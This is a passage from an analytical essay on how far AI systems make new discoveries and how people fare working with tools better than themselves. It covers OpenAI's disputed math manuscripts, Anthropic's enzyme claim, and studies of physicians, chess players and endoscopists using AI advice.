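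Another risk is that an "open" problem has already been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. An overlooked solution is less likely for the 68, because specialists have studied many of them closely, but it can't be ruled out for every one.

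The 3% figure also went out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release came on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased internal model. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it reported progress on roughly 9% of them. Some of the results are only partial solutions.

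OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to produce a full solution even if the problem is "open". The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

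Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more than others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code at first. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It says it found these problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

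Engadget reported that an independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had confirmed the results. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group said its involvement did not validate them.

Even a Lean proof can leave doubt about what someone has proved. In September the same model produced a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the proof in the paper is not the one the computer checked.

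On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another prize problem, about the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI has a stake in this claim, and outsiders cannot check it yet because the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Missing failures

Companies choose which results to announce. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical advances by Astra. It acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that it did not disclose how many. For the October release, OpenAI gave the total of about 4,000 but did not identify the problems its model had failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too.

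A list of successes doesn't show how reliable a system is. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 4,000 problems. It will solve about 40, enough for a company to fill an impressive announcement. But a mathematician who brought the model a problem of her own would have only a 1% chance of getting an answer.

The missing failures matter much less for whether a tool can produce new results at all, because one correct proof of a previously unproved statement shows that it can, however many attempts came before it. So there is strong evidence that these systems can find new mathematics, but most of the evidence about how often they will do it on a problem the user chooses comes from Epoch's small test.

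### A disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that agents running on its model Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, and researchers first noticed it as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA.

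Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates over 21 hours, which were then narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

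Nobody yet knows what the system does. The work has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, since they do not demonstrate gene editing. In Anthropic's announcement, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude.

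Mestre's complaint raises two questions. One is whether anything from his conversations reached the agents, for example through training data. The coincidence alone doesn't show that it did, because DNA databases are public and two groups searching them for odd enzymes may well find the same one. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre began using Claude. If that model also found the pattern, a leak would not be needed to explain the discovery.

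It also matters who had the result first. If Mestre is right that the findings are essentially the same, the agents' result was not new, even if they reached it without his help. They would still have done in a day what took specialists much longer, which is a good reason to use such a tool but a weaker claim than Anthropic's.

### Answers, methods and questions

People set the goal in every one of these cases, but some goals were much more specific than others:

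| Case | What people asked for | What checked the result | Who chose what to report | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | A win at Go | The rules, for the whole game only | Nobody, since the match was public | Professionals studied the move |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | A higher score on a stated problem | A short program | DeepMind | Anyone can repeat the check |
| Erdős set | A proof or disproof of a stated conjecture | Lean | Epoch, which counted every failure | Epoch, not OpenAI, ran the test |
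| 722 manuscripts | Solutions to about 4,000 problems | Lean, for about 42% of main results | OpenAI | Incomplete |
| Enzyme | "Interesting new examples" | Laboratory work, with the function still unknown | Anthropic | Experts interested, novelty disputed |

A new answer, a new method and a new question are separate achievements, and the case is strongest for new answers. Lovelace wrote that a machine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform, but nobody knew what steps to give a machine to disprove problem 1. Epoch knew only how to ask for a proof or disproof and how to recognise one.

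New methods are harder to identify, though AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices is plainly one. A long proof may also contain a new technique, but other mathematicians have to understand it before they can use it elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, so it may be some time before anyone can say how much of its reasoning is new.

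People may also have contributed more to the reasoning than the first announcement suggests. One of OpenAI's ten results in August concerned whether any groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry, lack a property called soficity. Scientific American reports a mathematician's view that two recent papers had already made crucial progress and that OpenAI's first press release left them out. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. These disputes are about credit for the methods and don't affect whether the proofs are correct.

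The evidence is thinnest for AI systems coming up with new questions. In mathematics, people can already recognise a good problem before anyone has solved it, and catalogues like Bloom's list hundreds. Choosing among them can be most of the work. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable also solved the soficity problem when people gave it to them after OpenAI announced its result. This suggests that models could have produced some results earlier if someone had asked. But knowing that a problem has a solution is a large hint, so it doesn't show that either model would have succeeded in July.

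OpenAI chose the Navier–Stokes problem for an ordinary human reason, competition with a rival company. It says it set its model to work on the million-dollar prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Most modern research consists of working out what the question is, according to the mathematicians behind First Proof, a set of research problems whose answers they had kept private (reported in a roundup by Anthropic, 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work closer to this than proving a given statement. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected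 both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

People had chosen the questions in this study too, so the agents fell short in the research that followed. An open-ended question leaves the researcher to decide which experiments would answer it and when the evidence is good enough, and no checker can detect a bad decision. The study covered only two cases, though, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. A stronger study would have judges compare the agents' papers with the authors' own without knowing which was which.

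OpenAI reports a similar division of work between people and AI. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". This is evidence about who chooses the questions at OpenAI, but only weak evidence about what its models could choose, because a company might keep that decision for people even if its models could make it well.

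A model may already have chosen some of its own problems. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. But mathematicians often end their papers with narrow open questions, and OpenAI's staff could have gathered thousands of these without thinking of any themselves. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that an OpenAI team built the sets of unsolved problems behind the release. The company's advisers had asked it to publish all its prompts, which would show where each question came from, but Engadget reports that it did not.

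The enzyme may be the best example of a system finding a question. Nobody told the agents to look for repeated DNA beside the gene, and since the enzyme's function is unknown, what they found is mainly something to investigate. This took no initiative, because their assignment was to search for anything interesting. A user can get a good new question from a tool by asking for one, but somebody then has to find out whether it was worth asking, in this case by working out what the enzyme does.

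## What happens to people whose tool is better than they are

Dennett thought people could safely hand over the drudgery of thought if they didn't delude themselves about the machines and kept up their own skills. He expected people to overestimate how much a useful assistant understands, as users of the early chatbot Eliza did, and then ask too much of it. He wrote "use it or lose it" about skills, and warned that people who depend on a tool may be helpless if it shuts down. He cited no experiments for either worry, but researchers have since tested both.

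### The person, the tool and the pair

Many people hope that a person with a good tool will do better than either could alone. To see how often this happens, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did together. Because the tasks had different scoring systems, the researchers converted every result to a common scale:

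g = (pair's average score − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

A g of −0.5 means that the pair did worse by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The pair outperformed both when the person was better than the system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54).

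In one of these experiments, the system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

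Most of these experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. Pairs did better at creating things such as texts and images, with an average g of 0.19, though there were too few such results to rule out zero. Most of the studies also predate today's language models, so they are better evidence about how people use advice than about current tools.

### Why overruling a better tool is costly

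A user who cannot tell good advice from bad lowers the pair's score towards her own. Suppose a user gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a tool gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 63 questions, only the tool on 27, only the user on 7, and neither on 3. If she settles the 34 disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair gets 80 right, which is better than her score alone but worse than the tool's. If she could always tell who was right, the pair would get 97.

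A study of skin doctors shows where real users fall between these extremes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, saw the answer and sources offered by a system called CORA, and could then change their minds. CORA looks up passages in medical texts and has a language model answer from them. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

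| First answers | Decisions | What the physicians did next |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA right | 171 | Switched to the right answer in 110 and stayed wrong in 61 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | Kept the right answer in 31 and gave it up in 17 |
| Both right | 473 | Changed to a wrong answer in 6 |
| Both wrong | 44 | Stayed wrong in all 44 |

The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. But CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. They got 31 cases right by rejecting bad advice. They got 67 cases wrong that CORA had right, mostly because they rejected good advice.

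Leaving aside the six odd cases in which both had been right, a pair beats its tool only if

B × s > G × (1 − r)

where B is the number of cases in which only the user is right, s the share of those in which she rejects the bad advice, G the number in which only the tool is right, and r the share of those in which she accepts the good advice. The physicians rejected about 65% of the bad advice. At that rate they would have had to accept more than 82% of the good advice to beat CORA, and they accepted 64%.

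The requirement gets stricter as tools improve, because there are fewer mistakes for the user to catch. Suppose the physicians had been right and the tool wrong in 10 cases instead of 48. Even if they had rejected all the bad advice, they would have saved just 10 answers, and they would have had to accept over 94% of the good advice to meet the requirement.

### Physicians with a chatbot

When a tool produces a whole diagnosis or treatment plan, its user has more ways to ignore it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only ordinary reference works. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial had only six cases and could not rule out a modest benefit, but the physicians clearly failed to get most of what the model could offer.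 Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impressions, but tested neither explanation.

A larger trial with a newer model found that access to AI improved physicians' plans, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since revised), 101 American generalists wrote plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Those who used the chatbot exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out good recommendations it had given them.

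Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the chatbot did alone. The physicians would not have needed to tell good advice from bad. Combining the lists helps because most of the serious errors, by people and models alike, would be omissions, and a longer list leaves out less. But the scoring counted only harm to the patient, not the cost of extra tests, so it probably overstates the benefit of long lists.

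Less experienced users may gain more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, none of the unaided students found the right diagnosis, so students had little reason to prefer their own ideas to the model's.

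### Wrong advice that looks right

Dennett worried more about people trusting machines when they shouldn't than about people ignoring them. Chanda and colleagues found that whether physicians trusted a wrong answer from CORA depended largely on its sources. In cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the claim, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign sources at random, so a plausible wrong answer may have made its sources look better, rather than the sources making the answer more convincing.

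Experience only partly protects people from a tool's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters gave ten correct suggestions first to build trust, then made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

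The same review cites an experiment in which bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. So reminding people that a tool is mindless may not help much. They need a way to recognise a particular bad answer, which general warnings about machines don't provide. In another trial, 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse when a model's suggestions contained planted errors.

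Practice with feedback looks more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. In the typical study, people did about 30 cases in a single session and never found out how they or the system had done, so they had little chance to learn when to trust it.

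When the system explained its answers but people got no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, though the confidence interval included zero. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. Feedback is also harder to get outside a laboratory. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong.

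### Twenty-five years of playing chess with computers

Chess players have worked with a superior tool more than almost anyone else, and they get quick, clear feedback. In 1998, the year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 in ordinary rapid games. The computers removed much of Kasparov's advantage because they let both players avoid tactical blunders.

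In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Many of their opponents understood chess much better, but Kasparov credited the amateurs' win to their skill at using the computers' advice, which involved getting the machines to examine positions deeply and comparing the results.

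That advantage did not last. According to Gwern, human mistakes were deciding games within a few years. He writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, without giving data, that people's contribution later shrank largely to preparing openings. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which makes it hard to tell whether the people still add anything.

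Other fields may differ from chess. A chess program has all the relevant information on the board, whereas a doctor can notice things that may be missing from a patient's record, such as fear or the smell of alcohol. People will probably remain useful for longer where they have information that the tool lacks. But if chess is a guide, skill at combining advice stops being enough once a tool makes very few mistakes that its user can recognise.

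### Do skills waste away?

The best-known evidence that people can lose skill after they start using such a tool comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can draw a box around anything suspicious on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI, comparing the three months before their centres introduced such a system with the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

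The doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers quoted in The Hospitalist. The researchers also said the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They found this surprising, but some of the difference may be chance, since a centre that happens to have a good three months will usually do less well in the next three. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain part of the fall.

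A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
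|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the system's help. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after using it as before, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything. This result is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group had also gained more than a year's experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

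Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the system, which would make it more like a lapse in attention than a lost skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the system than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Because the Norwegian trial counted only larger polyps, it would not have shown any decline in finding very small ones, where such systems often help most.

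Beginners who learn with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning the training at random. A stronger study would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI for a year, then test them all without it.

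Skill at arithmetic has declined since calculators arrived, and few people mind, because calculators hardly ever fail. Losing a skill matters more when users need it to catch the tool's errors. An endoscopist who has stopped looking carefully will also miss the adenomas that the system misses. Dennett listed his two conditions separately, but they are linked, because people who neglect their skills will find it harder to see where a tool goes wrong.

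### Learning from AlphaZero

Users could also learn from a tool that is better than they are. DeepMind researchers tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself and may therefore use ideas that people have never had. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) describes the experiment.

AlphaZero cannot explain its moves, so the researchers had to extract the ideas themselves. The program internally represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers took positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another and looked for a simple pattern in the numbers that was stronger along the preferred line. They called such a pattern a concept.

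Many of these patterns would be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed a pattern, and kept the pattern only if the weaker program then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded patterns that fitted human games too well.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. They had learned from examples alone, since the concepts had no names or verbal explanations.

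The study had four players and no comparison group, so they may have improved through practice, or the later puzzles may have happened to suit them. It also didn't test whether they went on to win more games. Still, it is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a program that cannot teach. The program did nothing on its own initiative, so people had to find the ideas, test them and turn them into lessons. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and an ordinary player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

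### Advice that users can check

Users don't need to match a tool's reasoning if they can check its answer, as they can with FunSearch's 512 points or a proof in Lean. A reliable verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, however little the user understands, so in these cases a less capable user doesn't worsen the combined performance of user and tool. Users still have to make sure that the computer checked the statement they care about.

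Most advice is harder to check, but the effort required varies widely. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who couldn't find the answer may not recognise it either. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly.

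Even in detection, the AI's advice is easy to check only when it marks something. A mark directs the radiologist to one spot on a scan, but to confirm that an unmarked scan is clear she has to read all of it. In a small study of ten British screening readers, which Sánchez also describes, the median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the system and 39% with it. Language models raise the same problem, because more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions, which a reader can miss even after checking every item listed.

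When users can't check individual answers, they can sometimes rely on a track record, as people do with weather forecasts, but someone has to compile it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Researchers who later reviewed 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to tally them.

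A track record is also evidence only about the kind of question it came from, as with the forecasting tournaments. A one-off decision, such as whether a town should close its only hospital, may never produce a track record, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.
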